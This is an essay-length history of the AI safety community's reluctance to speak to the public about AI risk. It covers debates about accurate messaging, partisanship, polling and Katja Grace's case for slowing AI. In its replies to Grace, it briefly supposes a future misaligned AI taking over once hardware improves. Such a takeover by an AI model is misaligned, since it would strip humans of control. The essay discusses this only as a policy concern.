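Shah objected to recruiting large numbers of people who would spread the message badly, but he did not argue for silence. He expected people to take AI risk much more seriously as the technology improved, whatever the community did, and saw his job as adding some good beliefs to "the oncoming deluge".

### How much fidelity a warning needs

In January 2024 another reader, Nicholas Kross, returned to Shah's comment and gave him some credit for it. His impression was that educated left-leaning people online had decided that the real danger was capitalism and that talk of extinction was hype from technology companies. But Kross thought hardly anyone had tried one honest message: companies are trying to build something smarter than people, the leading experts disagree about whether that is safe, and an unnecessary delay would be a much smaller mistake than extinction. Listeners can follow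 this message without understanding alignment, and it still holds if some details are wrong.

This is a good reply to the fidelity model. A short claim has few qualifications to lose, and a voter who remembers only that experts disagree about a possible catastrophe has remembered something true and useful. That voter knows enough to support caution but not to choose between safety rules, so Shah's objection still holds for that choice. But voters seldom write technical rules in any field, and they can demand that someone competent does. Vaughan later accepted part of this point, noting that some misunderstandings do more harm than others and that the original article had not considered how much was at stake in each case.

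Arepo offered the animal rights movement as a case where distortion helped. The movement changed the philosopher Peter Singer's original argument for animal welfare a good deal, and people who only cut down on meat follow a diluted form of the veganism he advocated, but Arepo thought both had been good for animals. The comparison works if half-understood concern about AI also leads to half of the right measures. Someone who eats half as much meat does roughly half as much good as someone who gives it up, but a safety test aimed at the wrong danger may do no good. A general slowdown is more like eating less meat, since even a partial one gives researchers some extra time.

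Experts and books did not guarantee accuracy either. Even Brundage and Goertzel had described the main claim of *Superintelligence* differently. The distortions the public heard from sceptical researchers, such as the line about overpopulation on Mars, were at least as crude as those in the celebrities' warnings.

### Who speaks when the careful stay quiet

Journalists can still write about people who avoid them. Arepo describes how a reporter from *The Economist* wanted to visit a hotel in Blackpool that housed effective altruists. A friend, mostly going by her own experience, advised the organisers against it, so they withdrew their invitation and turned him away at the door. *The Economist* ran the article anyway, remarking that none of the residents was keen to talk and ending with a neighbouring hotelier's complaint about the noise. Arepo had also heard of an organisation that lost a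 grant partly because it was too accommodating to the media.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, defended the caution. He said that almost everyone he knew who had given an interview about the community in the previous ten years had regretted it, because the journalists twisted their words. Another commenter recalled talking to a reporter who was supposedly writing about young philanthropists. The article instead condemned them for caring more about poverty abroad than about the opera. Others had given interviews and did not regret them, and Habryka conceded that he had probably heard more about the bad cases.

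The commenter John Maxwell pointed out that counting regretted interviews cannot show whether giving interviews improves coverage, because an interview may go badly and still produce a better article than the journalist would have written without it. He suggested, half joking, that somebody should accept or decline interviews by coin flip and then compare the articles, but nobody seems to have done so.

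The same problem affected ideas about the long-term future, which include much of the case for taking AI risk seriously. *Translating EA online content* reports that German media coverage of longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the distant future, was mostly negative, and that the movement had no introductory texts on it in German. People reading about longtermism in German could therefore easily find criticism of it but hardly any defence.

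The argument about first impressions was weakest for AI risk, because the public already had one. Films had given people an impression of murderous robots decades earlier, and the headlines of 2014 and 2015 had reinforced it. Further outreach could only replace that impression with a better or worse one, and it would have been hard to do much worse. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, started from the same assumption, that the public was going to believe something about AI safety and had better believe something near the truth. Its author feared botching the attempt and warned colleagues not to sound certain or condescending, but also reported being repeatedly amazed at how easily laypeople accepted that AI might be dangerous, and how hard it was to convince experts.

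## From 2016: fear that AI risk would become a partisan issue

Some people in the AI safety community feared that one American party would take up AI risk and the other would then dismiss it because of who was raising it, even if the warning reached the public undistorted.

Most voters have no time to study a technical subject, so they rely on politicians and commentators they trust. While both parties are undecided, evidence can persuade people on either side. Once an opinion marks someone's party, changing it means disagreeing with friends and leaders, and people look for faults in the other side's evidence. New laws then have to pass with one party's votes. This is difficult in the United States Senate, where most bills need 60 of the 100 votes, which neither party has had alone since early 2010, and a treaty needs two-thirds. The most pessimistic people in the community had the most to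 lose from a partisan split, because they wanted an international treaty to stop or slow AI development.

### Climate change as the model

American politicians did not always divide by party over climate change. George H. W. Bush promised to fight the greenhouse effect during his 1988 presidential campaign, and another Republican, John McCain, co-sponsored a bill to limit emissions in 2003. But Republican and Democratic voters' views were already diverging. The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap analysed ten years of Gallup polls that asked whether the effects of global warming had already begun. In 2001, 60% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans thought they had. By 2010 the figures were 70% and 29%, and the gap had grown from 11 points to 41.

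The average of the two parties fell only from about 55% to 50%, so a poll that reported one figure for the whole country would have hidden nearly all of this change. McCright and Dunlap also found that more educated Democrats were more concerned about warming than other Democrats, while more educated Republicans were only a little more concerned than other Republicans, or even less. This is indirect evidence that facts had stopped changing people's minds, since the more educated Republicans had presumably heard at least as much of the science as the rest of their party.

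### Who made the argument before 2023

Few people in the community wrote this fear down before ChatGPT. Karnofsky came close in Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), where he called AI risk a cause in which it would be easy to do harm while trying to do good. He believed that efforts to raise its profile had already contributed to inaccurate media coverage, which made premature or counterproductive regulation more likely. But he was worried about bad laws, which can have bipartisan support, rather than about partisanship.

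Carrick Flynn, who managed FHI's AI strategy programme, expressed a similar worry a year later in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, a post he has since marked as no longer endorsed. He reported a wide consensus in the community against proposing concrete policies too early, apart from a few safe ones. For example, nobody knew whether to want a national AI laboratory or strict liability for accidents. People who had lobbied for a law would find it difficult to ask for its opposite later. Flynn advised people to seek influential positions and wait until researchers had worked out what to ask for.

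The clearest early statement about partisanship is in *trying for five minutes on ai strategy*, a LessWrong post from the late 2010s. Its author thought it important that AI safety not become polarised "the way e.g. climate change has", and had not seen anyone else say so. The author was starting a doctorate in philosophy, said they knew basically nothing about the subject, and had spent about an hour thinking about it. A commenter later searched LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum and found no other post on the question. People may have discussed it often in private, but there is little evidence from the time that this fear guided the community's strategy for years.

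The post also connects this fear with the norm against public outreach. Its author reasoned that if outreach is a mistake anyway, polarisation is easy to avoid, because nobody has to talk to lay audiences. But global coordination would probably need politicians, who attend to what voters care about. A campaign would then have to make AI safety a national issue without making it a party issue, and the author suspected that most national issues are polarised to some extent.

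The author and the commenter had different ideas of how polarisation happens. The author assumed that when one party takes a position, the other tends to take the opposite one. Andrew Yang, who talked a lot about automation, had just dropped out of the race for the 2020 Democratic nomination. The author thought that if Yang had won the nomination, Donald Trump might have taken the opposite view of AI and his voters might have followed.

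The commenter thought polarisation had a deeper cause. Slowing AI down would hurt companies and people who benefit from AI, and they would use politics to defend themselves. Joining an existing party is much easier than building a new coalition, so they would ally with one party and their opponents with the other. The commenter therefore considered polarisation almost inevitable unless AI safety turned out to be easy or AI improved too fast for politics to matter. The author objected that AI companies, unlike oil companies, had embraced much of the concern. The commenter replied that the companies had perhaps won over the optimists and intimidated the pessimists, who knew they would lose an open fight and were waiting for a better time.

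The two accounts lead to different advice. If partisanship depends entirely on which party speaks first, advocates should approach both at once. If it depends on money, no choice of messenger will prevent a fight, and silence only delays it until somebody proposes a rule that costs companies money.

### Doubt as a political tool

In 2018, Seth Baum, who directs a think tank called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, used its *October Newsletter* to announce two papers that bear on the commenter's account. The first, "Superintelligence skepticism as a political tool", begins with the tobacco industry's response in the 1950s to evidence that smoking causes cancer. To make regulation seem premature, the industry only had to persuade officials and the public that the science was unsettled, not prove that cigarettes were safe. Opponents of regulation later used the same tactic on acid rain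 and global warming.

Baum took no position on whether sceptics of superintelligence were right. He thought most of them were honest and saw only hints that some were not. Some AI academics seemed to play down grand predictions to protect their field, which had lost funding after earlier promises failed. Executives such as Mark Zuckerberg had a commercial reason to call AI harmless, although that does not prove they were insincere. In a survey he cited of 45 projects to build AGI, only two dismissed concern about the risks.

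He nevertheless expected organised doubt to work even better for AI than it had for tobacco:

- Many of the people who understand AI best are paid to build it. Baum compared this to having the agronomists who grow tobacco study whether it causes cancer.
- Sincere doubt was already common among researchers with no ties to industry, whom the public would find more credible than a company.
- Nobody can settle the question by experiment. The basic physics of global warming fits in a simple laboratory demonstration, but there is no such demonstration for a machine that does not exist yet.
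- Companies such as Facebook and Google control much of what people read.

Baum also described an alternative, in which companies try to avoid regulation by expressing concern to look responsible. So far the large AI companies have behaved more like this. Several of their leaders have warned publicly about extinction, and the industry has argued against regulation more by citing innovation and competition with China than by denying that superintelligence is possible. That could change if a government proposed a rule that seriously threatened their profits.

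Baum's second paper argued for stopping false beliefs about superintelligence before they spread, because psychologists have found such beliefs hard to correct afterwards. Vaughan and Todd used a similar premise to justify delaying outreach, but Baum concluded nearly the opposite, that researchers should build a scientific consensus on superintelligence and then draw attention to it.

### The quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety

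Before 2023, the nearest thing to a partisan split was between researchers in "AI ethics" and researchers in AI safety. The first group studies harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, invasions of privacy and the spread of false information, while the second mostly studies possible catastrophes. A person can worry about both, and some rules, such as independent testing of AI systems, would help with both. But the loudest people on each side dismissed the other. Critics saw safety researchers as well-funded technologists who treated science fiction as more urgent than injustice, and many safety researchers regarded present harms as minor compared with extinction.

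In 2023, a researcher who had been a junior member of FHI recalled that the staff discussed this around 2019. He had guessed then that the divide had a decent chance of "exploding" once AI worries became mainstream, because part of academia would oppose talk of AI risk in the name of ethics. He suggested supporting people from each camp to attend the other's conferences, and writing papers that explained one side's concerns in the other's language. When the staff asked who had time, the answer was "no one". He was already busy with research, a summer school and several other projects, and Toby Ord was writing *The Precipice*, which the researcher still considered a better use of Ord's time. He said FHI had dozens of topics that each deserved an organisation but got about a fifth of one junior person's time.

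This account deserves some caution because it is one man's memory of a prediction that came true. When warnings about extinction filled the news in 2023, several prominent ethics researchers called them a distraction from harms that companies were already causing. Noema's essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* repeats the complaint, arguing that in the United States, Britain and the European Union "the political energy clusters around future, speculative systems".

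Publicity made this quarrel worse, but it began years earlier among academics, the audience preferred under the quiet norm. American conservatives tend to associate research on bias with the left, so a joint campaign by the two sides could have ended the dispute inside universities but made Republicans more suspicious of the whole subject. None of the FHI recollections mention this difficulty.

### What voters think

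*Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a report by FHI's Center for the Governance of AI based on a survey of 2,000 Americans, noted that public opinion had not shaped much of the discussion of AI policy so far. The researchers expected public opinion to become more influential, as it had on immigration and climate change.

By late 2025 most Americans favoured caution about AI, and Republicans and Democrats still held similar views on it. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told 80,000 Hours (2025) that Pew had found no significant difference between the two groups in their use of AI, excitement about it or concern.

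Pew regularly asks people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In 2021, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. In June 2025, in a survey of about 5,000 adults, the figures were 50% and 51%. The 14-point gap had closed while AI was becoming far more prominent, whereas the partisan gap on climate had widened.

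In spring 2025, Gallup asked people whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Among Democrats, 88% chose the rules, as did 79% of Republicans. The nine-point gap matters little when large majorities of both parties agree, although the question's mention of data security probably made agreement easier.

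The parties did disagree about whom to trust. Yam reported that 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Pew had collected those answers in August 2024, under Joe Biden. When it asked a similar question in 2025, after Trump had returned to office, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, against 36% of Democrats. The slight change in wording would not explain this reversal, so many respondents were probably judging the president.

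These polls contradict the simplest version of the fear, that AI would divide voters as soon as they heard about it. None of the questions mentioned extinction, so the polls are much weaker evidence about that risk. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Voters are unlikely to divide over a risk that few of them think about. Seismic also found that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men. American women vote Democratic more often than men do, so that difference could become a party gap, although Pew's figures show no sign of it yet.

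It is also early to judge whether AI risk will become partisan. The greenhouse effect became front-page news in 1988, and 13 years later Democrats and Republicans were only 11 points apart on whether warming had begun.

### Politicians and donors

Politicians divided over AI regulation before voters did. In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models. The Republicans promised to repeal it in their 2024 platform, saying it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. This looks like the pattern the LessWrong author had feared, in which one party adopts a subject and the other opposes it, although the Republicans' complaint fits the order's provisions on discrimination and civil rights better than its provisions on safety tests.

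Other disputes have cut across party lines. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a measure that would have discouraged states from regulating AI, which much of the technology industry had supported. That September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that the government evaluate advanced AI systems before companies release them. In February 2026 Bernie Sanders, a socialist senator, met Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at MIRI's offices. Hawley and Sanders disagree about most things, but both distrust large technology companies, and that distrust may predict a politician's position on AI better than party does.

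The industry has spent money on both parties. Leading the Future, a network of campaign funds backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims $140 million, according to Transformer. It has separate committees for backing Republicans and Democrats. This suggests that the industry sees AI regulation as contested within each party, since a donor who expected one party to protect AI companies and the other to regulate them would have no reason to fund both.

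The AI safety community's funders and members leaned towards the Democrats. Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, pledged $20 million in 2016 to help elect them. Flynn lost a Democratic primary for Congress in Oregon in 2022, despite more than $10 million of support from a committee financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. Flynn campaigned mainly on preventing pandemics, but a Republican who looked into who funded AI safety research would have found these ties to the Democrats even without a public campaign on AI. Opponents later used such ties to attack safety advocates. Democrats did not embrace the community, however. A former Biden official told Politico, in a remark quoted by Transformer, that people on the left in Washington think effective altruists are "the devil".

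### Whether silence would have prevented it

Defenders of the quiet norm have one good argument, based on how Congress works. Legislators from different parties often cooperate on subjects that voters and journalists ignore, because neither side can gain anything by fighting over them. Commentators call this "Secret Congress". A small budget for testing AI systems might pass this way, and a noisy campaign for it might lead someone to oppose it.

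The argument covers only measures that cost nobody much. A law that stopped companies from training more powerful systems could not stay secret, because those companies would lose billions of dollars and would say so publicly. As the LessWrong commenter saw, people who want to slow AI down will be opposing powerful interests however quietly they speak. Although the 2023 order came largely from officials and their expert advisers, the kind of work that the norm allowed, and most voters never read it, it became a line in a party platform within nine months. Public alarm about AI was also high that year, so it is unclear whether the order would have escaped attention in a quieter one.

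The history of climate change is not an argument for silence either. Fossil-fuel companies and their allies organised a lobby in 1989, before most Americans had a firm opinion, and they would have had the same reason to do so if activists had kept quiet. But the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula examined decades of American news coverage and found that Republican scepticism tended to rise after prominent Democrats had spoken about the climate. This supports the idea that people react against the other party's leaders. It is a reason to find Republican messengers early, and to be nervous that the first famous politician to visit MIRI's offices is Sanders.

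Transformer argues that by working behind the scenes the community left a vacuum that industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals filled. The lobbyists would surely have got involved anyway, and people who object to a data centre near their children's school did not need to hear about superintelligence to do so. But because the community stayed quiet, politicians first heard about AI mostly from others. Alex McCoy, who works on building a left-wing coalition at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that organised constituencies will shape what it does.

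The commentator Anton Leicht still opposes building a popular movement. He thinks the community's best assets are its experts' credibility and the vague support most people already give to regulating AI, and he worries that a badly run movement could ruin both. But vague support can also disappear without activists being involved. About half of Republicans accepted in 2001 that global warming had begun, and by 2010 only about 30% did.

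## 2021 to 2022: objections to silence before ChatGPT

Some people in the AI safety community were arguing against its silence on AI risk before ChatGPT brought the subject to a mass audience. Katja Grace made the fullest argument in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, which appeared on 22 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release. But she had been debating the issue with colleagues for many months and had given an interview about it by mid-September.

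Grace wrote about slowing AI down, and public outreach was only one of the methods she considered. Whether AI can or should be slowed matters for outreach because a campaign has to ask for something, and voters could usefully demand little if the answer is no.

### Early dissenters

Otto Barten, the Dutch founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, had argued since 2020 that nobody should build a technology that might end humanity until they had proved it safe. He found little support for this among rationalists and effective altruists, and concluded that the main reason was their hopes for a high-tech future. The Observatory addressed people outside these groups, arguing that a society that knew about existential risks would put more talent, money and political effort into reducing them than a small network could. It later ran experiments on whether media coverage raises awareness.

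Andrew Critch, a researcher who left MIRI around 2017 to return to academia, kept telling colleagues that ordinary people understand AI risk easily. He had explained it to Uber drivers, academics and strangers at public events. He thought the argument was simply that things smarter than us can outsmart us and cause us trouble, so he found it strange to talk of a large inferential distance. He wrote in December 2022 that on LessWrong it had felt "fraught to even suggest" that outsiders might recognise the danger and be worth working with. One reader called this unfair, arguing that the whole field of AI governance is based on that idea. The two may have had different outsiders in mind, since people in AI governance mostly talked to officials and experts.

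Another contributor recalls telling Yudkowsky in July 2021 that making dangerous research embarrassing would help. In this account, Yudkowsky replied, "That's not how human psychology works." The contributor later disagreed, because scientists already shun some research, such as human genetic engineering, partly for its bad reputation.

### Despair about alignment

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, and that people should work to improve its slim chances of survival so that it would at least die with more dignity. The post could be read as an April Fools' joke, but an essay he published that June was just as bleak.

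The quiet norm had depended on the hope that a few able researchers would solve the problem without the public's help. MIRI's founder had now given up that hope, but he did not turn to the public. In a passage that Grace quotes, he denied that the problem was mainly one of "getting people to listen". He thought that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

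Others drew the opposite conclusion within days. On 5 April, the pseudonymous lc (2022) compared AGI to an Iranian nuclear bomb in *What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like*. Israel tries to delay the bomb rather than staking its survival only on shooting down missiles. lc argued that people who were pessimistic about alignment should likewise try to delay AGI, for example by persuading leading researchers to stop. *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)* complained that MIRI could have told everyone else to try another approach while it kept working on alignment.

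Grace agreed with lc that there had been a "quasi-taboo" on slowing AI down. One reader of her essay unintentionally illustrated it by warning that some people saw such advocacy as close to treason, that much of the subject was an information hazard, and that "I've already said too much here". Yet lc's post eventually collected 678 points from LessWrong users, about twice as many as Yudkowsky's. People were evidently free to approve of the idea, at least under a pseudonym, but few of them acted on it. Another writer, who published *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy* in 2022, recalled a year later that most people had thought slowing AI impossible or undesirable, partly for reasons that "in hindsight looked pretty dumb".

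### The contest for short arguments

In April 2022 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, and several colleagues offered $20,000 in prizes for short arguments that AI safety matters. They wanted lines and paragraphs that would persuade officials, technology executives and AI researchers. The norm against public outreach allowed people to approach all three groups.

The contest was nevertheless very controversial on LessWrong. One of the organisers recalled in 2023 that people had essentially found it too close to political advocacy. He thought this wariness was fair enough on a research site, but said it had "a chilling effect" on people who wanted to do advocacy that many LessWrong users later considered necessary. The critics had a point, because a contest for persuasive lines rewards persuasion whether or not the lines are accurate. One-line arguments can still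 be true, though, and any effort to write well for busy people also rewards persuasion regardless of accuracy.

The same organiser said that nearly all the entries were poor and that the organisers never used them for direct outreach, although some of the ideas turned up elsewhere. One prize-winner had not noticed any policymakers using similar language. The contest therefore provides little evidence about whether short arguments persuade anyone, but it does show that some of the community's resistance was to the style of mass persuasion, whoever the audience was.

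### Grace's case

Grace began by complaining that the community was less ambitious about slowing AI than about aligning it. In her imagined dialogue, people who fear AI propose to design a godlike machine of perfect goodness, and after a decade and a half they admit that this is hard. When someone suggests stopping the dangerous machine, they answer that they may be arrogant but are not delusional enough to try coordinating so many people. Grace did not know which task was harder, but she objected that people met the difficulties of alignment with enormous efforts and treated the difficulties of slowing AI as a reason not to think about it.

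She had no firm opinion on whether any particular attempt to slow AI was wise, but thought the first guess should be "probably". She used "slowing AI" to mean reducing the general pace of progress, moving effort from more dangerous work to less dangerous work, or halting some kinds of work until people could be confident that the work was safe.

Many people assumed that someone will always build a valuable technology. Grace answered with cases where caution or ethics had held one back:

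- American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year, from the 1970s to the 2000s.
- Early researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, agreed to a moratorium and then to rules that prohibited some experiments.
- Countries avoid cloning people or altering their genes without any explicit agreement between them, although doing it might make a country more competitive. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of embryos that became babies.
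- Concern about safety has slowed nuclear power, fracking and geoengineering.

Valuable technologies also stall when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concluded that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

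Her list is good evidence that restraint is common, but not that it is wise. Some readers thought the strep vaccines and much of the genetic research should have gone ahead. Another pointed out that countries had held back nuclear power while building thousands of nuclear weapons, so restraint might stop useful AI but not military AI.

The hardest objection for Grace concerned small improvements. A reader asked whether anyone should build an AI system 1% better than the best existing one. The answer will usually be yes, because the new system will be slightly more useful and won't kill anybody. Nobody knows which improvement will be fatal, and a single company that disagrees with the rest can make it. Cloning a person is easier to prohibit because everyone can tell when somebody has done it.

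### Whether AI is an arms race

Grace thought coordination could happen without a world government or a treaty that every country had a reason to break, which is what people usually pictured. Nearly everyone avoids eating sand because it is a bad idea, with no need for enforcement, and people avoid wearing Victorian clothes in the street because others would find it odd. She thought that if AI was likely to kill its builders, spreading accurate information might be enough to make most of them stop. If it was not quite that dangerous, public disapproval and similar laws in different countries could still help a good deal.

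She used three games to explain why a race is not inevitable. In the first, an ordinary arms race, a side loses one unit by building weapons, and a side with more weapons takes ten units from the other. In the second, building any weapons destroys everything, so both sides lose ten units and a side that builds loses one more. In the third, the chance of destruction is 50%.

| Your result | Neither builds | Only you build | Only your rival builds | Both build |
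| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary arms race | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| Certain destruction | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| 50% chance of destruction | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

In an ordinary arms race, you do better by building, whether or not your rival does, but if destruction is certain, you do better by not building. If the chance of destruction is 50%, you do better by making the same choice as your rival, so both sides can stay out of the race if each expects the other to.

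Grace admitted that she had invented her numbers, and the conclusions depend heavily on them. With these payoffs, a country should always build if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and the median AI researcher puts it at only 5% or 10%. But the payoffs also treat extinction as no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 units, a country should not start building alone once the chance exceeds about 8%, although it should still join a race that its rival has started. The games therefore don't show that countries should hold back, because a country can't work out whether to race until it has decided how likely extinction is and how much worse it would be than defeat.

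Grace also tried a more detailed model, in which safety work by one side partly helps the other. In one example, the chance that an unaligned AGI would cause doom was only 7%, and the rival was doing no safety work. The best strategy was still to put everything into safety and let the rival win, because that work would bring the rival halfway to a safe system.

### Scott Alexander and the AI companies

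Grace was partly answering Scott Alexander, who had collected reasons not to slow AI in an August 2022 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as members of one "fossil fuel community" who all went to the same parties. AI safety worked like this, he wrote, and two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI.

He saw advantages in the arrangement. He thought a campaign to shame AI companies would most hurt those capable of shame, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and would give the lead to companies such as Facebook. If the American government restrained them all, its rules would not bind China. Using made-up dates, he asked whether people would rather have superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. The companies also paid for good safety research and gave researchers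 access to their latest models. If the safety community fought them, ordinary AI researchers might come to see the community the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

Grace thought it was wrong to call a request for caution a betrayal. She argued that AI researchers don't want to destroy the world and that many of them share the concern. In her view, they have no right to endanger everyone, so people who object are not cheating them. She conceded that companies might retaliate, but said people should then describe the problem as a fear of punishment.

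She also asked who "we" were in sentences such as "if we slow down, China will win". Even if the safety community had to stay on good terms with the companies, most people are outside that community and have as much at stake. This is her best answer to Alexander and a strong reason to inform the public, because people cannot object to something they have not heard about. She was also impatient with the assumption that nobody could influence other countries. She had recently written to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia, and perhaps a hundred had replied, much as Americans would.

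In March 2023 Alexander complained that people were citing his essay *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* as an authority against slowing AI. He said he did not oppose slowing it and had only tried to explain the state of the discussion. He had even conceded part of Grace's complaint before she made it. When he told AI policy specialists that an agreement with China sounded really hard, they asked whether it was harder than alignment, and he gave in.

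### What the public could do

Telling the public was one of about ten methods on Grace's list, which also included persuading researchers and funders to stop, and restricting the supply of chips. She suggested demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, science fiction, television appearances, opinion pieces and help for people who were already worried. She thought that if people widely condemned progress towards dangerous AI, this would affect which jobs people took, what companies allowed and what laws countries passed.

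Grace did not think this would be difficult. She could not remember having trouble discussing AI risk with strangers, and a make-up artist in a shop had once given her a long speech on the dangers of AI. She tentatively guessed that the immovable sceptics were mostly intellectuals in the same social circles as the safety community. One effective altruist replied that friends and family always reacted as if the idea were crazy. These anecdotes cannot establish how the public would respond, but Grace also cited a representative British survey in which only two of eight common stories about AI's effects caused more excitement than concern.

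A month earlier, Rohin Shah had warned that people who misunderstood the danger would demand useless remedies. Grace answered this kind of worry by arguing that slowing a whole field takes much less understanding than steering it, and that ignorant regulations slow things down every day, usually by accident. This argument works only if the aim is a general slowdown. But Grace also hoped that specialised AI would keep improving medicine, and clumsy rules could easily obstruct that too.

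### Replies to Grace

Shah gave three reasons for scepticism. First, chips and algorithms would keep improving during a slowdown, so a misaligned AI that arrived afterwards would find it easier to take over. Second, restrictions would probably fall hardest on careful companies. A worried public might demand limits on companies that said they were building AGI, while less careful ones avoided those limits by calling their systems tools. Third, he had limited time and preferred to spend it on making AI safe.

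*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from the London AI safety company Conjecture, disputes a similar argument by another researcher, who thought that holding back today's systems would only make progress faster later. Conjecture replied that progress compounds, so a little extra speed now could bring the first lethal system much closer. This counts against deliberately speeding AI up, but does not fully answer Shah. His first objection is weaker if a slowdown also covers chips, as Grace had suggested. A law could meet his second by measuring the computing power a company uses, whatever the company calls its product. His third, as he said, explains his own choice of work, so it is no reason for other people to keep quiet.

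peterhartree shared the essay with effective altruists in *Katja Grace* (2022). Miles Brundage, who had joined OpenAI since reviewing *Superintelligence*, replied that the essay grouped very different things under one label. He said that discouraging investment in computing power would slow AI, but agreeing on good safety practices or raising the alarm might not, and that many of these things were already happening. He agreed that there was little work on reducing the rate at which AI improves. His reply suggests that the taboo applied less to caution in general than to explicitly trying to slow AI down, which Grace had also noticed.

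Other readers doubted that governments would act even if they understood the risk. One of them, John Wentworth, had asked Critch in an earlier discussion why anyone expected governments to ban dangerous AI when, even after a pandemic, they were still funding gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Someone replied that the United States had already taken the drastic step of denying advanced chips to China. But those controls restrain a rival, so they are poor evidence that a government would restrain its own companies.

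### Whether there were simply too few people

In 2023 a LessWrong reader asked why the community had been so unprepared to talk to the wider world. Several people who had been involved answered that the community had been too busy with other work and had no policy of silence. The former FHI researcher who had wanted to calm the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety gave another example from the same period. FHI had begun a project on "robust communication", which would have tested public messages about existential risk and developed simple accounts of future problems that people could share without sounding extreme. The project did not progress because FHI had nobody to work on it.

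In 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that only about 400 people worldwide worked directly on preventing an AI catastrophe, around three-quarters of them on technical research. One commenter asked whether any of the likely communicators could have used their time better. Rob Miles and Kelsey Piper were already addressing the public, and Jason Matheny had founded a Washington think tank that advised officials on new technology. Most of the others were computer scientists with no particular talent for talking to people. Voters had also cared far more about the economy and health care for 15 years, and a media plan would have gone out of date every couple of years.

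This is a good defence of what particular people did, but it is less convincing about the field as a whole, because funders and organisations decided whom to recruit. If 5% of those 400 people had worked on public communication, that would have been 20 people, and they need not have been researchers. Money was also available by 2022, as the spending on Carrick Flynn's campaign for Congress had shown. One respondent suggested that a large donor should have spent up to $1 million several years earlier on five to ten accessible books about AI and other risks.

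A shortage of people also cannot explain why anyone objected to outreach that others were willing to do. The contest's organisers had found the time and prize money but still met hostility. One respondent, who had organised volunteers to build an introductory website on AI safety, said the community's thinkers had little faith in public debate and sometimes discouraged people from trying to reach a broad audience. Another said that people around MIRI and LessWrong had more or less actively resisted marketing for the masses. Like the accounts of overwork, these are recollections from 2023.

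The shortage of communicators probably explains most of the inactivity before about 2020, when even institutions that wanted to study public communication could not find the staff. It explains much less by 2022, when the norm was partly causing the shortage. The community recruited through long technical essays and treated advocacy as slightly disreputable, so it attracted few communicators and could then truthfully cite the shortage as a reason not to do outreach.

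Hendrycks did much less technical work in 2022 and turned to outreach because he expected interest in AI to surge. He expected this partly because well-connected guests at a rich person's party before ChatGPT's release were becoming anxious about AI. Shah had also expected concern to spread, but he did not see how he could improve the public debate, so he chose to work at a company where he could advise people making important decisions. He had assumed that the community would ask for more as it gradually convinced more people. The speed of the change surprised him, and he said that if he had foreseen it, he would have wanted more "huge asks" ready in advance.

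## 2023: ChatGPT and the turn to the public

Followers of the quiet norm had assumed that they could decide when the public first thought seriously about powerful AI. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, they no longer could. The Existential Risk Observatory surveyed seven groups of Americans in April 2023, and at least 80% of each group knew of ChatGPT. People were going to form a view of AI whether or not the AI safety community helped them. That spring, some of the community's best-known members began to address the public directly, as did several of the researchers the community had hoped to persuade.

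### Ten weeks of warnings

The first big public warning was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. The institute's 2015 letter had called only for research, but this one called on every AI company to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for at least six months. If the companies did not agree quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They cited risks ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to losing control of civilisation, and wrote that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions.

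In 2022 Scott Alexander had worried that a fight with AI companies would make ordinary AI researchers see the safety community as an enemy. But Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers they most admired, signed the open letter on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Business Insider counted 1,125 early signers, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Asking for a slowdown evidently did not make people outcasts, but no leading company paused. Interest in the letter faded quickly. A copy that the Future of Life Institute made on 5 May lists 27,565 signatures, and the total later reached only 31,810.

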